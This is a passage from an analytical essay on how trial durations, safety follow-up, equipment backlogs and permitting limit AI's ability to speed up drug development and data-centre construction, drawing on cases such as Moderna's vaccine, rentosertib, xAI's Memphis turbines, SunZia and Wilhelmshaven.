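The design took only two days because scientists had done most of the design work before the outbreak. They already knew from related viruses that the spike protein makes a better vaccine when it is locked in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. If development time included that earlier research, thinking and laboratory work would make up a much larger share of it.

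### Why the rest took less than a year

Earlier practice helped with manufacturing as well as design. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that Moderna and the NIH had agreed to treat the new virus as a dry run even before its sequence was public, to find out how fast they could respond. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine. The company had also enrolled more than 1,400 people in trials of other vaccines. Enzymes make mRNA in a tank, so Moderna did not have to wait weeks for cells to multiply, as antibody makers do.

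Moderna and the NIH also overlapped the trials. In March, when the first volunteer had just received a dose, Moderna was already making doses for Phase II. The Phase I volunteers were due to stay under observation for 12 months after their second injection, so the first of them would finish around April 2021, four months after the vaccine was authorised. But under its trial plan (Moderna, 2020), Moderna still needed early Phase I results on safety and immune response, a safety report from Phase II, and evidence of protection in animals before starting Phase III.

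The company prepared to make millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This carried the same kind of risk as ordering a motor before the engineers have settled the design. Governments took on much of the risk by paying in advance.

The epidemic itself also sped up the trial. *From Bench to the Clinic* gives the size of Phase III as 30,420 volunteers at 99 centres, half of whom received a placebo. As *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19. Since the groups were the same size:

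efficacy = 1 − 11/185 = 94 percent

Only about 1.2 percent of the placebo group fell ill. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the researchers would have needed ten times as many volunteers, or ten times as long, to count the same number of cases.

### The waits that remained

Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis included only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose and at least five severe cases in the placebo group. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) explained that the follow-up was meant to catch side effects that appear weeks after an injection.

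The dose interval and the follow-up took up about 89 of the roughly 144 days from the start of Phase III to authorisation. Faster thinking could have shortened only the remaining 55 days, which went on enrolment, analysis and review. A different product could have shortened the two waits, since a one-dose vaccine has no dose interval.

The FDA could have asked for less follow-up, but some of its outside advisers thought two months was already too short. The FDA (2020) reported this concern in a presentation, where it also warned that the speed of development was making people hesitant about the vaccines. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, likewise argued that public confidence would depend partly on the length of follow-up. A vaccine authorised a month earlier might therefore have reached fewer people.

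### Deliberate infection and the 100 Days Mission

In 2020 some researchers proposed vaccinating a small group of volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, instead of waiting for them to catch the virus by chance. Supporters argued that every week saved would prevent many deaths. Critics replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young people might not apply to the elderly. Researchers also had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The first such study of COVID-19 began in Britain in early 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

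Deliberate infection would also have saved less time than it might seem, because cases in the ordinary trial accumulated during the same weeks as the safety follow-up. Researchers would still have needed a large group to check safety, because a small trial is poor at finding rare side effects. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence). That is 3 percent for 100 volunteers and 1 in 5,000 for the roughly 15,000 people Moderna vaccinated in its trial.

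The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Moderna needed 65 days to reach its first volunteer. The 28-day interval between doses and two months of follow-up bring the total to 154 days, even if one large trial replaces all three phases and enrols everyone on the first day.

Planners therefore hope to do more of the work in advance. Researchers would develop a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses and test its safety in people before an outbreak, and hospitals would keep trial networks ready. But the next virus may not resemble any of the prototypes. Reaching 100 days would probably also require a one-dose vaccine or a shorter follow-up before first use, and the FDA's advisers have already objected to shorter follow-up.

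### Eighteen months to a drug candidate

Insilico Medicine's drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Approved drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. One AI system ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. Its top target from one class of enzymes was TNIK, which nobody had studied as a target for treating IPF. A second system generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first successful molecules bound to TNIK well, but they dissolved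 poorly and the liver broke them down too quickly, so the company had to improve them.

It took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as typical, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives 3 to 5. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure is the company's own. Those 18 months also include a lot of physical work, since Insilico typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

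The company then tested rentosertib for safety in 78 healthy people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this stage ended about 30 months after the search for a target began. In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day, the highest single dose, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo.

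These results are promising but uncertain. The 95 percent range was 11 to 186 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and −116 to 76 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a range of about −10 to 250, so the drug may have had no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but these figures do not support that. Seven of the 18 patients in the 60-milligram group had serious adverse events, compared with three of 17 on placebo, though the drug did not necessarily cause them. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that 12 of the 18 completed the treatment and that seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver problems.

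### Four years for the next trial

Insilico Medicine gave the first Phase III patient a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial will compare 52 weeks of rentosertib with 52 weeks of placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports the company's planned dates, which would lead to approval in September 2030 if all goes well.

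| Part of the plan | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling patients | 26 |
| Treating the last patient | 12 |
| Producing first results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 6 |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

Under this plan, rentosertib will be approved about 129 months after its target was discovered at the end of 2019. Finding a candidate took 18 of those months, or 14 percent. If that step had taken no time, approval would come after 111 months, a speedup of 1.16 times.

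Enrolment takes longer than any other part of the trial. The plan is to enrol about 12 patients a month, or one every four months at each centre. Doubling the number of centres would cut enrolment from 26 months to 13 if each recruited at the same rate, but it would cost more, and centres in the same region may compete for patients. AI could also help hospitals find eligible patients faster.

Insilico has already saved time by going straight from Phase IIa to Phase III in China without a Phase IIb trial, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. As a result, it enters its largest trial with evidence from only 18 patients per dose. For comparison, the main trial of nerandomilast, another drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, had 1,177 patients and measured lung function after 52 weeks, according to *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with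 Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

### Typical durations and odds

The American trade association BIO published averages for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Years | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years. A drug entering Phase I has about an 8 percent chance of reaching approval, calculated by multiplying the four shares.

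If discovery takes four years and is followed by 10.5 years of trials and review, halving discovery time cuts the total from 14.5 years to 12.5, or by 14 percent. Instant discovery would cut it to 10.5 years, a speedup of 1.38 times. Both gains would be slightly smaller if the total included the animal safety tests between discovery and Phase I.

### Years per drug and drugs per year

Better design may increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the time each one takes. If 100 candidates enter Phase I every year, about eight are eventually approved. If better predictions doubled the share that passes Phase II, from 29 to 58 percent, about 16 would be approved, but each would still take 10.5 years.

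A company could also double its approvals by starting with twice as many candidates at the old success rate, but it would need twice as many patients and trial centres. The table shows how many drugs would enter each phase per year.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's odds | 100 | 52 | 15 | 8 |
| Twice the Phase II success rate | 100 | 52 | 30 | 16 |
| Twice as many candidates | 200 | 104 | 30 | 16 |

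Raising a drug candidate's chance of success in trials can shorten the wait for patients whose disease has no treatment, even if no trial becomes faster. When companies try one approach after another, each Phase II failure adds several years to the wait, and a higher chance of success means fewer failures, on average, before the first success.

So far, the evidence that AI improves these odds is weak. Buntz reports that about 40 percent of AI-derived drugs pass Phase II, roughly the same as other drugs. This estimate of the usual rate is higher than BIO's because the samples differ. Early failures include a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI. The clearer gain is in the number of candidates. By July 2026, Insilico had chosen 31, of which 13 had permission to enter human trials, and it chose nine in the first eight months of 2026. Only one of them, rentosertib,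 has reached Phase III.

More drug candidates may not lead to treatments for more diseases. The newsletter writer liangchang argues in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* that AI makes it cheaper to design drugs but not to find out which targets matter, so companies will crowd around the targets they already trust. More than 300 clinical programmes already target CD19, a protein on certain immune cells. Finding a new target can require a lot of physical work. The company Regeneron sequenced genes from about 640,000 people to find rare variants that protect against obesity, and five years later no drug based on the discovery had entered a human trial.

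liangchang points out that the chance of approval fell from about 10 percent in 2014 to 8 percent in 2020, despite much better tools. But those figures are too old to test the AI systems of 2026. Rentosertib is a better test because its target was new as well as its molecule, and a success in Phase III would be evidence against liangchang's view, though only from one drug.

### Amodei's estimate

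In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

He listed five things that could limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some questions require new data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and the requirement for trials. Physical laws set absolute limits. He expected AI to find ways past many of the other limits over time, for example by designing better experiments.

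Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup for a whole field, and much of that estimate rests on running many more projects in parallel. For a single project to go ten times faster, Amdahl's law requires that the steps left at their old speed take up no more than a tenth of the original time. In rentosertib's case, the steps after choosing the candidate take 86 percent of the time, so they would have to become faster too.

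At the average pace, a new drug that enters Phase I on the day powerful AI arrives would reach patients 10.5 years later, after the 5-to-10-year period has ended. Scientific knowledge could advance tenfold within the decade, but approved drugs could not advance as much unless trials also became much shorter.

Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs work only slightly, and that a drug with a large effect can get through much faster. He thought the mRNA vaccines, for example, could arguably have been approved in about two months. But the dose interval and safety follow-up in Moderna's Phase III trial alone took 89 days, so approval in two months would have required a shorter follow-up as well as faster work.

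Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that Amodei and other heads of AI companies know the technology well but also have an interest in raising money. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or weeks. Ten years is closer to how long the trials take than to how long the design takes, so AI would have to shorten the trials to bring the total close to months or weeks.

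Agrawal and colleagues expect trials and experiments to hold back the overall gains, perhaps for a long time. They cite an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 percent. Amdahl's formula gives the same result, 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

### Good drugs can still have slow trials

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, an essay for Asimov Press, Teslo responds to a later interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients and satisfying the regulator take about as long for an excellent drug as for a poor one.

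Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict unusually well how osteoporosis drugs will work in people, and 84 percent of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Researchers have to count fractures, which are rare even among patients at high risk, so the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Moderna's researchers also had to wait for participants to fall ill, but during the pandemic enough of them did within weeks.

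Teslo also doubts that AI trained mainly on data from cells and animals can predict a trial's result with near certainty. It would need more data from people, which come from the early trials she wants to speed up.

### Larger effects, earlier measurements and different rules

Amodei's point about large effects has a solid statistical basis. In a trial with two equal groups that counts events such as deaths or fractures, the number of events needed is roughly:

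events ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the hazard ratio, the risk at any moment with the new drug divided by the risk without it. The formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 630 |
| 0.6 | about 120 |
| 0.4 | about 37 |

The last row is plausible. liangchang reports a hazard ratio of 0.4 for daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that raised median survival from 6.7 months to 13.2 in a recent trial. If a drug cuts the risk of death by 60 percent rather than 20 percent, a trial needs about one seventeenth as many deaths to show that it works, so the trial can be much smaller or end sooner.

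This answers part of Teslo's argument, since a drug's quality affects the speed of its trial. But regulators also need to know about side effects, and they learn less about these from a smaller trial. Moderna's vaccine had a larger effect than daraxonrasib, and its makers still had to wait for the safety follow-up. For rentosertib, a larger effect could reduce the 26 months of enrolment, but the 52 weeks of treatment and six months of review would still take longer than Amodei's one year.

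Researchers could shorten the treatment period by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that changes earlier than the outcome patients care about. Teslo supports developing more of them. About 92 percent of US approvals in blood cancers rely on one, compared with about half in solid tumours. A 2015 study that she cites found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money and attributed the difference to their shorter trials.

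AI can help find surrogates, but people still have to check that they predict the real outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial showed that some of these drugs increased deaths. "Ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, are a new candidate surrogate. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that six of these clocks all gave lower ages for patients who took the drug. The data covered 42 patients and 12 weeks, which is too little to show whether a lower reading means a longer or healthier life.

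Checking a surrogate can itself take years. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density instead of fractures as the outcome measure in osteoporosis trials. She blames most of the delay on data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for work that benefits everyone, and a slow, unclear approval process. Faster analysis would have helped little until companies shared the data.

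For early trials, she recommends something like the Australian system, in which an ethics committee reviews most studies and the regulator only receives a notification. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that trials there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. The COVID-19 vaccine is stronger evidence that institutions can save time, because regulators and companies fitted all three phases into nine months. But they had public money, a common disease and an outcome that appeared within weeks, all of which an osteoporosis trial lacks.

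## Electricity for a data centre: supply lead times, permits and consent

A large data centre, where AI companies train and run their models, can use as much electricity as a city. The building takes about two years to construct. Arranging the electricity often takes longer, because the owner must wait behind other customers for equipment, and for permission from utilities, regulators and sometimes courts. Most of these waits come from queues and decisions, which people could in principle change, rather than from a biological process such as cell division.

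### Which chain decides the date

Several chains of steps run in parallel. The builder gets local permits, then constructs the building. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load, then adds whatever is missing. A factory makes the transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the building can use. A company that doesn't want to wait for the utility can generate its own power, usually with gas turbines, but it has to order the turbines too.

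*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts data centre construction at roughly two years and the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks. The largest transformers can take four years, according to PwC analysts cited in *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (pv magazine, 2026). *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for delivery in 2031, at least four and a half years later. The table combines these figures with invented ones for design (16 weeks), permits (30 weeks), grid connection (156 weeks) and final installation and testing (20 weeks).

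| Chain | Weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Design, average transformer, installation | 16 + 128 + 20 | 164 |
| Design, permits, construction, installation | 16 + 30 + 104 + 20 | 170 |
| Design, grid connection, installation | 16 + 156 + 20 | 192 |
| Design, largest transformer, installation | 16 + 208 + 20 | 244 |
| Design, new large turbines, installation | 16 + 234 + 20 | 270 |

With an average transformer, the project takes 192 weeks, and the grid connection determines that total. If design took no time, the total would fall to 176 weeks, a speedup of 1.09. If the company instead found a site with a spare connection, the total would fall to 170 weeks. Permits and construction would then determine the total, with the transformer path only six weeks shorter. A project that needs one of the largest transformers takes 244 weeks however quickly the utility works.

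Connection times vary too much for a useful average. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the big cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years to be connected. Utilities traditionally study requests in order of arrival, and each result depends on the projects ahead. If one of those drops out, engineers may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. Projects often drop out of the similar queue for new power stations. Only 14 percent of the capacity that joined the American queues between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Faster computation would help with the studies, but not with building any lines they show to be necessary.

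### What a lead time is made of

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually design each one for its site. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind copper coils around it, dry the insulation in an oven, fill the tank with oil and test the result. The average wait from order to delivery rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president. One American factory disclosed a five-year wait.

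The average of 128 weeks comes from Wood Mackenzie's survey in the second quarter of 2025, described in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The same survey gave 144 weeks for transformers that connect power stations to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that disconnects circuits. Industry newsletters were still quoting 128 weeks in August 2026, so the average late that year may be different.

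Past lead times give a rough estimate of how much of the current wait is backlog. If manufacture and shipping still take no longer than the entire wait did in 2021, they account for at most 50 of the 128 weeks, and backlog for the other 78 or more. Shortages of copper and core steel may also have slowed the factories, which would make the backlog somewhat smaller. The split for turbines is less certain because it assumes that making one takes one to two years.

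| | Manufacture | Shipping | Backlog | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average large transformer | up to 44 | about 6 | at least 78 | 128 |
| Large gas turbine | 52 to 104 | about 4 | 126 to 178 | 234 |

Shipping takes the smallest share of a large transformer's lead time. A voyage of 10,000 nautical miles, about the distance from South Korea to Texas through the Panama Canal, takes 30 days at 14 knots. The fuel a ship burns on a given route rises roughly with the square of its speed, so sailing 25 percent faster would save six days but burn about 56 percent more fuel. The heaviest transformers weigh more than any ordinary cargo aircraft can lift, and after the voyage they need special railcars or slow road convoys.

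### Why better design doesn't shrink a backlog

A supplier with a full order book works through it at the rate its factories allow. By Little's law, as for wafers in a chip factory, the wait for a new customer is roughly:

wait ≈ orders outstanding ÷ output per year

GE Vernova's turbine backlog was 116 gigawatts in July 2026. The company says it aims to build about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 24 by 2028. The backlog would take 5.8 years to build at the first rate and 4.8 years at the second, which is consistent with the delivery dates in 2031.

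Designing a better data centre doesn't change either number. Neither does designing a better turbine, if the same factory has to build it after its existing orders. Buyers can get equipment sooner by paying for priority. Some developers now pay a premium for a place in a transformer factory's schedule before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine. But this delays other customers' orders, just as urgent lots of wafers delay other lots.

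The wait shortens for everyone only if manufacturers produce more or customers order less. Increasing output also takes time. Siemens Energy expects its first American factory for large transformers to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open what would be the country's largest in 2028. Manufacturers also hesitate to build for demand that may not last, because a boom in gas turbines collapsed in the early 2000s and left factories idle. Better production engineering could get more from existing factories, and a very capable AI system might help with that, but output would still depend on the suppliers of steel, castings and copper.

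Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Prices have also risen 77 percent since 2019, which is hard to explain if factories have plenty of spare capacity. Some brokers quoted by Power Magazine nevertheless argue that there is no real shortage and blame the way utilities buy, though brokers have an interest in this view. If they are right, better purchasing, which is cognitive work, could save some buyers years, for example by accepting a standard model or a supplier they haven't used before. Given the evidence of a shortage, the brokers' advice could help a careful buyer without shortening the average wait much.

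### How builders avoid the queue

Developers who expect a long wait for equipment order it early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. Chevron took the risk that Microsoft would choose another supplier, although in this market it could probably have sold the turbines.

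Used equipment lets developers avoid the wait for manufacturing. Some refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. ProEnergy rebuilds retired airliner engines as 48-megawatt generators, and by late 2025 it had sold 21 of them, about a gigawatt in total, for two data centre projects. The supply of old engines is limited, so rebuilding them cannot replace making new turbines. Other developers look for sites that already have a grid connection. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, a company is building a gas plant for data centres on the site of a closed coal plant, where the power lines are still in place.

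The best-known example is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI used several of these methods together. In 2024 it moved into a disused appliance factory, which avoided most of the construction work. The company says it had 100,000 AI chips running after 122 days. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the roughly 150 megawatts the site needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

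The turbines were available without waiting in GE Vernova's queue, but they emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had a lot of industrial pollution. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines, none of which had an air permit. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The law centre, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, said no exemption applied and threatened to sue.

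In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones arrived. Opponents appealed. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring permits for such turbines even if they are temporary. By then xAI had brought turbines to a second site, just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where another dispute over permits followed.

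In effect, xAI went through the permit process while already running the operation that the permit was meant to authorise. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution, so this probably saved many months. A workshop that orders a motor too early bears the loss itself if the design changes, but in Memphis much of the risk fell on people living nearby, who had not agreed to it.

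### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. About 90 percent of the requested power was for data centres, according to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). Developers are very unlikely to build all of this, and ERCOT could not easily tell which projects were serious.

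Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that state regulators had already surveyed 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. Abbott gave this as a reason for the audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what each project had to disclose, including its finances, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise. Projects that refused to disclose this information would not get a connection.

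ERCOT postponed its Batch Zero study, which was to determine how much power it could allocate at once to a first group of large customers. It had planned to tell those projects on 7 August how it had classified them. Mondaq's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals For Statewide Audit, Stops Short Of Ban* notes that the order set no end date for the audit and left unclear whether a project could go ahead after passing its own part of the audit.

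Governor Abbott's pause on data centre approvals did not cover data centres that generate their own power, or places outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso. It also exempted projects of 25 to 75 megawatts, while about 300 large ones faced a possible delay, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The exemption for self-generated power gave developers in a hurry another reason to install turbines on site, which people worried about noise and pollution may not have wanted.

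By early December, 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered its more than 250 questions. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later, about four and a half months after the order. It also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, but only six projects had said they were open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

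The response rate rose from 7 percent to 95 percent once projects had to reply to get a connection, although the two surveys covered different groups. The threat of refusal probably mattered more than pausing the study. ERCOT could have continued the Batch Zero study while it waited for answers, then removed any project that failed to reply. It would have risked having to repeat the study, but it could have saved some of the four and a half months. The delay may grow, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office.

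### SunZia: fifteen years of permission, three of construction

SunZia is a power line about 550 miles long that carries electricity from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, for customers there and in California. Its developers applied in September 2008 to cross federal land. Construction began in September 2023, and the company planned to start full operation in 2026.

| Period | Main activity | Length |
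|---|---|---|
| September 2008 to January 2015 | First federal review | 6 years 4 months |
| January 2015 to June 2021 | State approvals, search for customers, change of route | 6 years 5 months |
| June 2021 to May 2023 | Second federal review | 1 year 11 months |
| May to September 2023 | Final conditions before work could start | 4 months |
| September 2023 to 2026 | Construction | about 3 years |

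Building twice as fast would have saved about a year and a half of the project's 18 years, while halving the time before construction would have saved seven and a half years.

A disagreement with the military took up much of the first review. The proposed route passed near White Sands Missile Range, and the Department of Defense said the line would interfere with weapons tests. In 2014 the two sides agreed that the company would bury some sections. New Mexico's regulators rejected the company's application in 2018. The developers later asked for a different route through the state, which required a second federal review. They also needed wind farms that would pay to use the line, so permits were not the only reason for the long gap between the reviews. Pattern Energy, which was developing the wind farms, bought the transmission project in 2022.

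The most serious objection remained unresolved. In Arizona the line crosses the San Pedro Valley, which the Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache Tribe regard as a place of great cultural and religious importance. The tribes asked for a different route, and in January 2024 they and two conservation groups sued the federal government, arguing that officials had allowed construction before properly consulting the tribes about the valley. A district judge refused to stop the work and then dismissed the case. In May 2025, when crews had been building for 20 months, an appeals court reversed the dismissal, finding that the tribes had a plausible claim.

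Fifteen years had therefore not been enough to reach agreement with the people who objected most. The tribes complained about how officials had consulted them, so a longer process of the same kind would not have resolved their complaint. Officials might have avoided the dispute by treating the valley as a single cultural landscape when they first compared routes, before the company had spent years on its preferred one.

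### What fills the time in a review

The main federal reviews of SunZia followed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires American agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Most decisions need only a short check, but the largest projects need an environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds or thousands of pages.

The environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2017 took four and a half years on average, from the public announcement of a review to the decision, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and another quarter took more than six. The table splits a 54-month review into stages, using each stage's average share of the time.

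| Stage | Share | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to draft | 58% | 31 |
| Draft to final version, including replies to comments | 32% | 17 |
| Final version to decision | about 10% | 5 |

Fixed waiting periods took up only about 5 percent of the average time. The rules at the time required at least 45 days for comments on the draft and 30 days between the final version and the decision, or two and a half months in total.

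Writing is only part of the first stage. Biologists may have to survey birds through a year of migrations, or look for a desert plant in the few weeks when it flowers. A better model might predict where the plant grows, but somebody would normally still have to check. Agencies also wait for the developer to send information or change its plans, for other agencies to reply, and for specialists who are busy with other reviews. Ruple and colleagues at the University of Utah studied more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions and concluded that many delays came from too few staff, unstable budgets, slow information from applicants and the requirements of other laws.

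Lawsuits can add years, though most projects avoid them. Bennon and Wilson of Stanford University found that opponents had sued over 28 percent of large energy and transport projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied cases that reached an appeals court between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the case, and the agencies won about 80 percent of the time. Critics conclude that most of these suits delay projects by years and change nothing. But the possibility of a suit may make agencies more careful in reviews that nobody challenges, and counts of court cases don't measure how often that happens.

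### Trials of AI in permitting

Several governments have tested AI on the paperwork. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Extract in three councils. It turned old planning documents and maps into digital records in about three minutes each, a job that typically took a planner one to two hours. Another British tool, Consult, took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

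These are large gains on single tasks. Extract was at least 20 times as fast as a planner. But a planning application can spend weeks waiting for a consultation to finish or a committee to meet, and neither trial measured how much sooner anyone received a decision.

A 2026 test by OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came closer to the work of a federal review. The two organisations had AI agents draft sections of environmental documents and specialists judge the results. They estimated that the agents could reduce drafting time by up to 15 percent. If drafting takes half of a 54-month review, which is probably an overestimate, a 15 percent saving would shorten the review by about four months. Better agents could save more, but even instant drafting would leave 27 months of other work, making the review twice as fast.

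Legislators and courts have so far changed how long environmental reviews take more than AI has. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for most environmental impact statements, and the median for those completed in 2024 was 2.2 years. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review has to cover. The same year the Department of the Interior introduced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects, with a limit of 28 days for a full impact statement and 14 days for a shorter assessment. It approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

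An agency with 11 days cannot survey a year of bird migrations. It can only use what it already knows about the site, which may be enough for an old mine that other officials have studied. People would find out whether it was enough only later, if the mine caused damage that a longer review might have predicted.

### Germany's first LNG terminal

Germany in 2022 provides the strongest evidence that governments can remove these waits. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the German government wanted to replace Russian gas quickly with liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, but the country had no terminal for unloading LNG. Workers began building a jetty at Wilhelmshaven on 5 May and finished it 194 days later. The terminal opened on 17 December.

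A law passed that spring removed much of the usual waiting. Authorities could skip the full environmental impact assessment for a terminal that would help with the gas shortage. They had to display the plans for only one week, and people had one more week to object. Lawsuits had to go directly to the Federal Administrative Court, so they could not spend years moving up through lower courts.

The law accounted for only part of the time saved. The terminal is a ship, the Höegh Esperanza, which stores liquefied natural gas and turns it back into gas. A shipyard had finished it in 2018, and the German government could charter it. A comparable plant on land would have taken years to build even with instant permits. The port also had deep water and existing jetties, and companies had been considering a terminal there for decades.

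Environmental groups pointed out at the time that the speed had drawbacks. The ship used chlorine to keep its seawater pipes clean and discharged treated water into the sea near a national park. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental organisation, went to court over this. It also objected that the permit allowed the terminal to import fossil gas until 2043, long after the emergency that had justified the hurry.

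### Can urgency or persuasion replace consent?

People who see long reviews as a political choice can point to Wilhelmshaven, where the government changed the rules within months because enough people agreed that gas was urgent. SunZia, by contrast, delivered no wind power for 15 years, and the people who would have benefited from cleaner air had no formal role in the process. People who can shorten a review can also be persuaded to do so. A developer who offers nearby residents lower bills, a quieter plant or a share of the income may win their support in weeks, and a very capable AI system might be good at finding offers that both sides prefer.

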